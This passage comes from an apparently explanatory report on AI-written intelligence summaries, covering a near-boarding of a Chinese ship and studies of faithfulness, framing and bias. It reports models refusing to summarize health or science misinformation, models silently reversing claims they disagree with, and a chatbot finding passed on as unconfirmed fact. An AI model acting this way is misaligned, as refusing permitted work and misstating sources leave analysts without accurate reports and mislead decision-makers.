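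The next opportunity to catch the error was the write-up. Software asked to put a finding into a standard format would not be expected to check whether the finding is correct. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers who read such a product would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence. The write-up could have corrected that assumption by stating, "A chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest and intercepts, and no analyst has confirmed it." Curveball's reporting on Iraq lost similar caveats before it reached decision-makers.

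A supervisor or second analyst could also have questioned the report before it went out, but it is unclear whether anyone reviewed it. Questioning it afterwards may have been harder because the author worked for a Pacific headquarters, while Central Command is responsible for US forces in the Middle East. If Central Command's planners acted on the report, they had probably never met its author.

CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The Pentagon's principles do require that its AI systems be traceable and that personnel exercise appropriate judgement over their use. But traceability is little help to a reader who does not know that AI was involved, which is one argument for the labels discussed in a later section.

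Commanders had the last chance to catch the error before the aircraft took off. A report that could justify an armed boarding of a Chinese ship warrants a check of the underlying intelligence, and that check eventually caught the error. If officials routinely do this before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late. But if the check happened only because one officer had doubts, the next false report might get through.

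Pressure for speed works against all of these checks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy for the Pentagon and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials could easily mistake review by a second reader for one of those barriers, even though it can catch false reports.

### Official responses

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific commented to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

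Feng's article appeared on 20 September in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, four days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks expected to cover AI. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told the newspaper that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from escalating into security crises, and that they could build these without sharing algorithms or military models. Shen was speaking as a scholar, not for the Chinese government, though a state newspaper chose to print his opinion. His proposal makes sense for this kind of error, because if the boarding had gone ahead, a quick way to tell Beijing that the intelligence was false might have mattered more than anything in the chatbot's design.

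### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, near the start of the same war, a missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the deaths at more than 150. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children were killed. US investigators concluded that American forces were probably responsible, but accounts of the cause differ.

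Many critics first blamed AI for the attack on the school, and they had some grounds for suspicion. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, though no public evidence shows that it suggested the school. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how far the strikes in Iran had relied on AI and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the attack on the school as a war crime.

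Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts. They said the site was a fixed target, probably from a list the United States had built over decades, while AI mostly helped with unidentified or moving targets. By their account, analysts overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the target database. Part of this account is inferred from how the military usually chooses targets, so it is weaker evidence than records of the strike would be.

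The *Los Angeles Times*, whose reporting The Decoder summarizes, focused on the records. In 2019, an analyst flagged the changes at the site using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The military later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, and the *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the system in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

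The explanations that blame analysts and those that blame records are fairly compatible. People failed to notice the school, and the commanders did not ignore the one warning that might have corrected the mistake, because it never reached them. AI could still have contributed indirectly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days and warned that human review was underfunded. Software that proposes targets faster than people can examine them leaves less time for each one. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional extra check on the intelligence behind this target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

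Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but it depends on what the software could search. A tool limited to the official database would have returned "naval facility" with no sign of doubt, while one connected to every collection might have found the 2019 note. But the chatbot in the ship case could draw on both public and secret material, and it still produced a false finding. Wider access makes a system more likely to retrieve the key document, but it also gives the model more loosely related fragments to combine into a wrong answer.

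### What the two cases say about frequency

The near miss shows that a chatbot's error can get from one analyst's desk to an operation with aircraft in the air, but not how often that happens. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had occurred before, so this was probably not a unique accident. Nobody can calculate a rate without counts of those errors and of the reports that analysts have written with AI.

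Even a complete count of reports would leave the error rate very uncertain if only one report contained a serious error. Suppose that commands had produced 1,000 comparable reports with AI and exactly one had gone badly wrong. The observed rate would be 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.003% to 0.6%. A command writing 1,000 such reports a year would therefore expect anywhere from one serious error in about 40 years to five or six a year.

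The known cases are not a random sample. The public heard about the ship because officials caught the error and several people were willing to talk. If a similar report had led to a boarding that found nothing, officers might have blamed bad intelligence without ever learning that a chatbot had supplied it. Accurate reports written with AI rarely make news, and neither do errors too minor to prompt a military response. Unreported errors make the tools look safer than they are, but the lack of coverage of accurate reports has the opposite effect.

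The school strike cannot fill those gaps, because no public evidence establishes that AI chose the target, but it does show that a fair comparison must include the errors people make without AI. Analysts and records contributed to more than a hundred deaths in that strike, with no proven AI error, while the chatbot's mistake killed no one, as far as anyone has reported. But officials stopped the boarding only at the last moment, so the difference in deaths is weak evidence of which method makes more mistakes. An agency could compare the two by tracing a random sample of reports written with and without AI back to their sources, including reports that nobody had questioned.

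## How faithful are machine summaries to the reports they condense?

Researchers use "fidelity" or "faithfulness" for how well a summary matches its sources, including their doubts and attributions, without omitting anything important. A perfectly faithful summary can still repeat false claims, such as Curveball's reports of mobile weapons plants that did not exist. Fidelity still matters because readers can judge a false report only if the summary conveys what the source claimed, how he said he knew it and who doubted him.

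### Seven kinds of error

Researchers classify summary errors in many ways. The seven kinds below, with invented examples, cover most of the errors a machine can make when it condenses intelligence reports.

| Kind of error | Source text | Summary text |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Two trucks left the depot on Monday. | Two trucks carrying missiles left the depot on Monday. |
| Distortion | The brigade will return to barracks by 12 May. | The brigade will leave its barracks by 12 May. |
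| Wrong attribution | An opposition politician claims that the army has called up reservists. The defence ministry denies it. | According to the defence ministry, the army has called up reservists. |
| Omission | The battalion moved to the border, as it does every April. | The battalion moved to the border. |
| Lost caveat | According to one untested source, the regiment has new radios. | The regiment has new radios. |
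| Overgeneralization | Three of the eleven conscripts we met had not received their pay. | Conscripts are not receiving their pay. |
| Conflicting sources merged | One report counts 40 tanks at the base. Another, from the same day, counts 4. | Reporting indicates up to 40 tanks at the base. |

These kinds of error overlap. For example, a lost caveat is an omission, but it is especially harmful because it makes the remaining claim sound more certain than it did in the source.

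Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. An analyst who opens the first report will look for missiles and not find them. But every word of "The battalion moved to the border" is in the source, and nothing in the sentence would lead her to look for the part about April. The tank count is also hard to catch, because "up to 40" is defensible and she will find the number 40 if she opens the first of the two reports. A summary can even slant a reader's judgement through its selection and order without containing any false statement, as the next section discusses.

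### How researchers measure fidelity

The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to have people read the source and the summary and rate how well they match. This is slow, and the ratings depend on the reader. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a test of machine summaries of clinical trials, one annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, the second-lowest of the six, because the summaries often got numbers wrong or made them imprecise. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how much another reader would have disagreed. Annotators can also find omissions, but only if they read the whole source and decide what mattered in it. Checking a summary of 400 reports this way requires the reading that the summary was meant to save.

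Claim-by-claim checking splits a summary into single statements and compares each one with the source. "The navy has asked a ferry operator to keep two vessels available next week" contains at least four claims: who asked, whom they asked, how many vessels, and when. Researchers can then compare models by the percentage of claims that the source supports. But splitting a sentence can remove a caveat. If this one also included "according to a dock worker", that phrase may not appear in any of the four claims.

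This method also misses all omissions, because it checks only the claims in the summary. Suppose a report contains 20 important facts and a summary includes five of them, all correct. Claim-by-claim checking gives the summary 100%, although it left out three-quarters of the important facts. A model could even raise its average score by writing less, since a shorter summary has fewer places for errors. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem. It found that about 1% to 18% of summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model, and that limiting their length cut the rate for Llama-70B, a general-purpose model, from 9.0% to 5.6%.

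The same study therefore scored completeness separately, as the share of the source's claims that the summary kept. Under a length limit, the most faithful model, ALLaM, wrote unfaithful summaries only 1.0% of the time but left out about a fifth of the source's claims. A summary has to leave some claims out, so that figure can't be treated as an error rate without deciding which of the missing claims a reader needed.

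Automatic judges make it practical to check thousands of summaries. A judge is either a second language model, which rates the summary, or a smaller program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The smaller programs can mark accurate paraphrases as errors. In *Faithful by Design*, such a program scored 600 summaries from each of three models, and the average scores were well below 0.5. The low scores may partly reflect real errors and partly plain-language rewording that no longer follows the source sentence by sentence. Language models used as judges tend to give higher ratings to text like their own, and they still have trouble detecting subtle changes in quantities, causes or the order of events.

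Checkers must also choose whether to compare a summary with its source alone or with outside knowledge as well. If a summary adds that a town lies 30 kilometres from the border and the source doesn't mention this, a source-only check marks the addition as an error, while a check against outside knowledge accepts it if it is true. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, argue that source-only checks treat human writers unfairly, because people tend to add true background on purpose while models more often make things up. Their argument is good for news or popular science but weaker for intelligence, where ICD 203 requires analysts to keep underlying information apart from their own assumptions. Even a true addition misleads readers about what an agent knew if it appears to come from the agent's report.

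### Tests on long texts and several documents

Liu and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison with human writers. They tested five models released by early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material that included Chinese literary texts, European Union laws in 24 languages and sets of English news articles on the same event. For each text, three paid annotators ranked one human summary and five machine summaries without knowing which was which, and rated each from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

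The annotators ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. The machine summaries conveyed less information even though they were longer relative to the source.

When the five models judged the summaries, excluding their own, they preferred the human ones even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Four automatic fact-checking methods also scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. The human lead grew when the researchers used newly commissioned human summaries that no model could have seen in training.

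A gap of half a point on a five-point scale is modest, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. The models also received a single standard instruction for each kind of text, so a system tuned for summarizing might do better. Humans still did better in this test on the two qualities that analysts need most.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. The models often overgeneralized findings, for instance by turning "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". The machine summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such a broad claim as human experts' summaries of the same articles. Prompts that asked the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The same error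 in an intelligence summary would turn two prisoners' complaints about an ammunition shortage in their regiment into a claim that the whole army is short of ammunition.

Models also change claims that conflict with what they learned in training. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for one claim, which agreed with accepted knowledge in one document and contradicted it in the other. Both documents presented the claim as the finding of a large study. All 22 language model versions tested summarized the contradicting documents less faithfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported about 99% of the claims that agreed with accepted knowledge and 67% of those that contradicted it.

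In the categories covering health and science misinformation and prejudice, Claude Sonnet refused to write the summary in 47% of cases and almost never reversed the claim. One version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the claim in 47% of cases in the same categories, with no sign to the reader. Prompting models to reason before answering usually made the largest ones less faithful.

An analyst at an agency that tracks propaganda needs to know when a hostile broadcaster tells villagers that a vaccine is poison. A summary that corrects the claim without marking the change hides what she is looking for. A refusal to summarize the broadcast is a nuisance, but she can at least see it and open the original.

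The study's overall figures probably overstate the harm to analysts. The study counts a change from "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, though an intelligence editor might ask for that change. On political and historical questions without a settled answer, every model summarized faithfully at least 87% of the time when asked directly. Most intelligence reports resemble those questions more than they resemble medical misinformation, because a model's training data can't show whether a brigade moved last night.

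Sources that disagree are harder to summarize. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2024), Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues gathered 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles, and tested whether models could summarize the points on which the articles differed. GPT-4 covered less than 40% of the differing information. That model is now old, but human writers kept their overall lead in Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which used the same collection. Liu and colleagues still list reconciling contradictory sources as a weakness of models.

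### When the system also finds the sources

Many tools retrieve documents before they summarize them, so their errors can come from either step. The best-known test of such tools, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. They put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

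The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, such as when a cited page did not support the claim or no source was given. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

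The journalists' examples match several rows of the table above. ChatGPT attributed a minister's description of the Ukrainian minerals deal to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker. It also wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, including altered and invented wording. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. The death toll of the Myanmar earthquake changed as rescuers worked. Nearly half of the answers about it had significant problems, excluding sourcing problems, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Questions about a developing crisis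 are much more like the earthquake question, because the facts keep changing.

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The true improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study treats an over-confident tone as an error in itself.

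The 45% figure comes from answers to questions, with the assistant choosing the sources. Nobody asked journalists to answer the same questions under the same conditions, so there is no human rate to compare it with. The figure is also more than a year old. The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the October 2025 numbers at a United Nations side event the following summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

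Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The first figure is higher mostly because its definition of failure is broader.

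Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, distinguished errors in finding a source from errors in extracting the answer from it. Over 14 days in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from each day's BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the six scored above 90%. More than 70% of all errors were retrieval errors, in which the chatbot found the wrong article or none. Chatbots that found a correct source almost always extracted the correct answer.

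By this measure, current models are good at extracting facts from a news article. But condensing twenty reports while preserving their uncertainty is harder, and the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the questions were not multiple choice. Accuracy was 79% on Hindi questions, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An analyst who asks about a region that gets little English-language coverage might therefore receive a faithful summary of the wrong sources.

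Questions with a false assumption lowered scores the most. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% when the question contained a subtle error, such as asking "Why did the navy reserve two ferries?" when the navy had reserved none.

### Why a guessing rate is not a summary error rate

Hallucination rates often come from tests of what a model can recall rather than how faithfully it summarizes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone planning to use the model for summaries could easily misread this to mean that more than half of its statements would be false.

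The model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly and held back on the rest. At that rate, a model that answered 70% of all questions correctly (an invented figure) would guess wrongly on 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of the total.

Even the 18% would not predict errors in summaries. The test supplies no text, so it measures whether a model admits that it does not know something. A summarizer has the source text and can fail by dropping a caveat or swapping two speakers, which a memory test cannot detect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, trace the guessing to tests that score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing doubt. The guessing rate matters for summaries when retrieval finds nothing useful and the model answers anyway, because the analyst then receives an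 answer from the model's memory in the format of a summary.

### What happens when models rewrite each other's work

Intelligence products, including those from Osiris, often summarize earlier summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a study of AI programs that pass notes to one another, notes that most of the related work it compares does not distinguish between compressing evidence once and compressing it again. Several experiments do show what accumulates along a chain of summaries.

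Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Factual accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French and several times faster when it was Thai. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the slabs had become one slab and the car was only damaged. By the tenth round, the lorry had become a bus and the pounds had become dollars. By the hundredth, a small car had received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

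No agency translates a report 100 times, and the models tested were weak by today's standards. Making word choice less random and instructions stricter also reduced the drift. But small changes appeared within two rounds, and a foreign-language post is translated at least once before anyone summarizes it.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) marked 26 details in an invented 195-word news article about a library renovation. They asked a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to share the "important parts" of the message with the next AI agent, and repeated this 100 times in each of 100 separate chains. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, but about half of the hedged statements were gone after a single step.

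A second experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored how assertive each one sounded from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so cautious texts became firmer and emphatic ones became milder. For an analyst this is worse than a uniform rise in confidence, which she could learn to discount. A tentative report and a well-supported one would reach her in the same moderate tone, and she couldn't tell them apart by their wording.

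Disagreement also faded. A text that presented three views on data privacy kept on average fewer than one of them after 100 steps, and only 59% of the final versions still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. Yet human readers rated texts from the end of the chains as more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts from them.

These experiments used one model and a handful of invented texts, and told the model to pass on the important parts, which encouraged it to cut. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) instead tested chains in which each model had to reissue a complete briefing of twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. After six hand-offs, a strong model had kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested. It kept all of them when the prompt told it to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.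 A weak model kept between 61% and 82%.

The results fit together if most of the damage comes from compression. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier experiment with chains of AI agents and found that the original's high accuracy came largely from an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Zeng attributes the collapses in other studies, including one in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, to stages that transform the content. Intelligence summaries have to transform content because a minister will not read 400 complete reports.

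Zeng's briefings contained no caveats, so his figures don't show whether caveats would have survived. He also planted a false name midway through some of the weak model's chains, and the error survived the next three hand-offs in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

### One report through three summaries

Suppose an agency's officers file this invented report:

"A mechanic at Karsk airbase, whom we met for the first time, told us that his cousin in the fuel section had seen tankers deliver extra jet fuel on Tuesday night. He thought it was for an attack, but added that the base also stocks up for its air show each June. We have not tested his access. Satellite images from Wednesday show nothing unusual at the depot."

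One model condenses each day's reports, a second writes a weekly regional summary from the daily summaries, and a third reduces the weekly summary to one line for a minister.

| Product | Wording | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summary | A new source at Karsk airbase reports that tankers delivered extra jet fuel on Tuesday night, possibly for an attack. Satellite images show nothing unusual at the depot. | The cousin, the air show, the untested access |
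| Weekly summary | According to a source at Karsk airbase, tankers delivered extra jet fuel on Tuesday, possibly for an attack. | That the source is new, the satellite images |
| Minister's brief | Extra fuel deliveries at Karsk airbase suggest preparations for an attack. | The source, the word "possibly" |

A checker who compared each text with the one before it would find little wrong. The weekly summary adds nothing to the daily one, and the only questionable change in the minister's line is from "possibly" to "suggest". But compared with the original report, the final sentence turns one mechanic's speculation about second-hand news into a finding.

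The most important detail the summaries omit is the air show. If the base takes in extra fuel for it every June, the deliveries are almost as likely without a planned attack as with one, so they should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack. The daily summary dropped this explanation, so neither the minister nor an analyst who reads only the weekly summary can know it. If the system wrote the minister's line from the original report, it would still have to cut most of the details, but it could keep "one untested source".

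Human editors made very similar cuts to the claims about Iraq's weapons, so the example doesn't show whether machines lose more than people do.

### How far the results apply to intelligence work

Public experiments on open-source intelligence systems are rare. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty listed hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a system built for this work. That study found a rate of 4%, in favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce.

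Their review also shows how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. But when other researchers had models sort incoming reports, investigate them and draft threat reports as analysts do, no model produced work of acceptable quality on the harder tasks. Both results come from models that are now old, so the contrast between the tests is more informative than the scores.

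Liu and colleagues also did not test social media posts or languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, which make up much of what an open-source team reads. Intelligence reports are full of second-hand claims, some of them deliberately false. Summaries of such material could easily contain more errors than summaries of carefully edited news articles.

Some differences favour the agencies, which can write detailed instructions, supply only approved documents and require a standard format. In Zeng's test, the weak model had more trouble recording the facts at first when it used a form with fixed fields, but it then lost only about 5 percentage points over the remaining hand-offs, compared with 22 when it wrote free prose. A separate field for source reliability might protect a caveat in the same way, though nobody has shown this on intelligence reports. Links to the source are less of a safeguard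 than they appear, since *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) found that a model can point to the right passage and still misstate it.

No public study compares machine summaries of intelligence reports with summaries by analysts working to the same deadline. The human writers in Liu's comparison ranged from professionals to crowd workers, and they made mistakes too. When every addition to the source counted as an error, human summaries of scientific papers scored below the models' average. An analyst with ten minutes to summarize forty cables might do worse than any of these writers, or she might do better because she knows which sources have been wrong before.

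ICD 203 would be a natural standard for such a comparison, but few public tests apply it. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* treats the matter as an open research question. The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, which flies reconnaissance aircraft, asked how anyone could verify that a language model meets the directive's standards of objectivity, independence from politics and traceability to sources. They considered the tools too powerful to ignore, but noted that a model may make up sources or give different answers to the same input, and that an agency would not trust a human analyst who did the same.

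Some of the standards are easier to test than others. Software can check whether each sentence of a summary links to a report, and a reader can check whether that report supports the sentence. It is harder to test whether a summary properly conveys a source's credibility, because the checker must first know what the agency thinks of the source. That information is often secret, and in Curveball's case even the analysts did not have it.

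## How can an accurate summary still bias a crisis judgement?

A summary can be accurate and still push its reader towards one conclusion, because writing it means choosing which facts to include, which to put first and how to word them. Communication scholars call this framing. In an influential 1993 article, Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy.

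Framing the same facts differently can change decisions. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described it as 400 people dying, 22% did.

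### One border incident, two summaries

Suppose an agency receives these invented reports about a neighbour's army:

- On Monday two brigades took up positions 15 kilometres from the border.
- The same brigades trained there in each of the past two autumns.
- In March the defence ministry announced an exercise in the area for this month.
- The brigades have set up a field hospital.
- On Wednesday soldiers and a border patrol exchanged fire, leaving one man wounded. Each side says the other fired first.
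- The brigades' commander said on television that his troops "will answer any provocation".
- Conscripts have told their families to expect them home by the 20th.

A model could summarize them in either of these ways:

| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| Two brigades have moved to within 15 kilometres of the border and set up a field hospital. On Wednesday soldiers exchanged fire with a border patrol, leaving one man wounded. The commander has warned that his troops "will answer any provocation". | Two brigades have returned to an area where they trained in each of the past two autumns. The defence ministry announced an exercise there in March, and conscripts expect to be home by the 20th. A clash on Wednesday left one man wounded, and each side blames the other. |

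Every sentence in both summaries matches the reports, but a reader of A would probably expect an attack, while a reader of B would probably expect an exercise.

The two summaries can lead to very different estimates. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate that the neighbour will attack this month, and believes that such troop movements are ten times as likely before an attack as at other times. After reading A, she should raise her estimate to about 34%. If she knows that the brigades come every autumn, her estimate should stay near 5%, because she would expect the movement whether or not an attack was coming. B is not always the safer summary, though. In 1973, Israel mistook Egyptian attack preparations for an exercise.

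The summaries differ in which facts they include, the order of those facts, how they describe motive, and how they attribute claims, since only B says the ministry announced an exercise. The analyst's request can bias all four.

### What goes in, and what goes first

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often news summaries frame a story, meaning that they impose a particular reading on it. It collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, and three language models voted on whether each was framed. In one example, the BBC's own summary listed the kinds of meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa and credited a study. One system's summary described a "growing scandal" and left out the study.

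In political news, the BBC's writers framed about 53% of their summaries, and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded that rate. Models trained specifically on BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training. An agency might therefore reduce framing by training a model on its own best work. The researchers measured the voting models' mistakes against 320 expert labels and corrected for them. But the systems date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates don't show whether a summary made its story sound more alarming or less.

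In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared the sentiment of each source text (positive, neutral or negative) with that of its summary and found a change in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases the summary favoured material from earlier in the text. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the sentiment changes for 1,000 interviews broadcast by NPR and CNN. Depending on the model, 7% to 9% of the summaries turned a neutral interview negative, while 9% to 13% turned a negative one neutral. These small, older models made negative interviews neutral more often than the reverse, and in a crisis that could delay a warning.

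A preference for early material could matter more when a model reads many reports at once. If it receives the reports in the order listed above, it reads about the field hospital well before the conscripts' messages home. Sorting the same reports differently could change the summary without anyone making an analytic decision.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test in which 70 people read either original product reviews or machine summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, so the test shows that a strong shift in tone can change a decision, but not how often ordinary summaries do so.

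Evidence from daily use is scarcer. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of live hotel-review summaries, found that they were more favourable than the reviews they summarized, especially for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Intelligence judgements also often depend on a few reports, but a travel site may prefer positive summaries for commercial reasons that an agency doesn't share.

Repetition also affects what a summary includes. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue, based on Amazon's review summaries, that summarizers pick out common themes and so give extra weight to fake reviews, which resemble one another. Sixty copies of the dock worker's post could likewise outweigh one careful denial, even if nobody had planned it.

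Some of the selection happens before a model reads anything. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, warn that a few outlets may disproportionately shape what AI search tools show. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which tested conflict forecasts for 22 countries, notes that GDELT, a large database of news events, indexes mainly English sources. It largely misses reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya and Burmese, so a summary built on it would leave out much of what people living through conflicts reported in those languages.

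### Motive and attribution

The motive for using force is often the hardest thing for an analyst to establish, and a single loaded word can lead the reader to assume one. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how wording affects the way models classify violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. They asked models to sort 1,000 events per country from ACLED, a project that records armed conflicts, into six categories, such as battle, protest or violence against civilians. Adding phrases that cast an armed group as illegitimate changed the answers of general-purpose models in up to 66.7% of cases in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria.

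Two models the researchers trained on 81,104 African conflict events almost never changed their answers because of loaded phrases, but they still favoured governments. In Nigeria, they treated state forces as legitimate 36.5% more often than non-state groups in the same tactical situations. Training a model to ignore loaded words therefore doesn't guarantee that it treats both sides alike. The general-purpose models tested were far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may be less sensitive to wording.

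A claim's stated author can matter as much as its wording. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model rated each statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with an author such as "a person from China" or another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

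Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named, but it fell in all four models when the statement was attributed to a person from China. On international politics, the drop was 24 percentage points for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, 14 for xAI's Grok 2, and less than 5 for the other two. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese author would be expected to follow Beijing's position.

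A source's nationality can be a fair clue to motive or bias, but a Chinese official who privately departs from Beijing's line is usually more interesting than one who repeats it. A triage system that marked down unexpected views might bury that official's report. The size of this effect in practice is unclear because the study measured agreement with opinions, not the credibility of reports. The pattern was also not uniform. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

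### The wording of the request

An analyst who already suspects an attack may ask "What shows that the brigades are preparing to attack?" instead of the more open question "What are the brigades doing?" *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether this kind of directional pressure changes the conclusions of fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

The researchers used data analysis rather than intelligence reports so that they would know the right answer. They generated five years of prices for 50 invented hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Prices at the merged hospitals then rose gradually in three departments and stayed on trend in the other three, for an average effect of 4.17% by the end. Each model received the same data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do,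 or to show that they do not. The researchers repeated each combination 15 or 30 times, and did the same with the data relabelled as shop revenue, for 2,160 runs in total.

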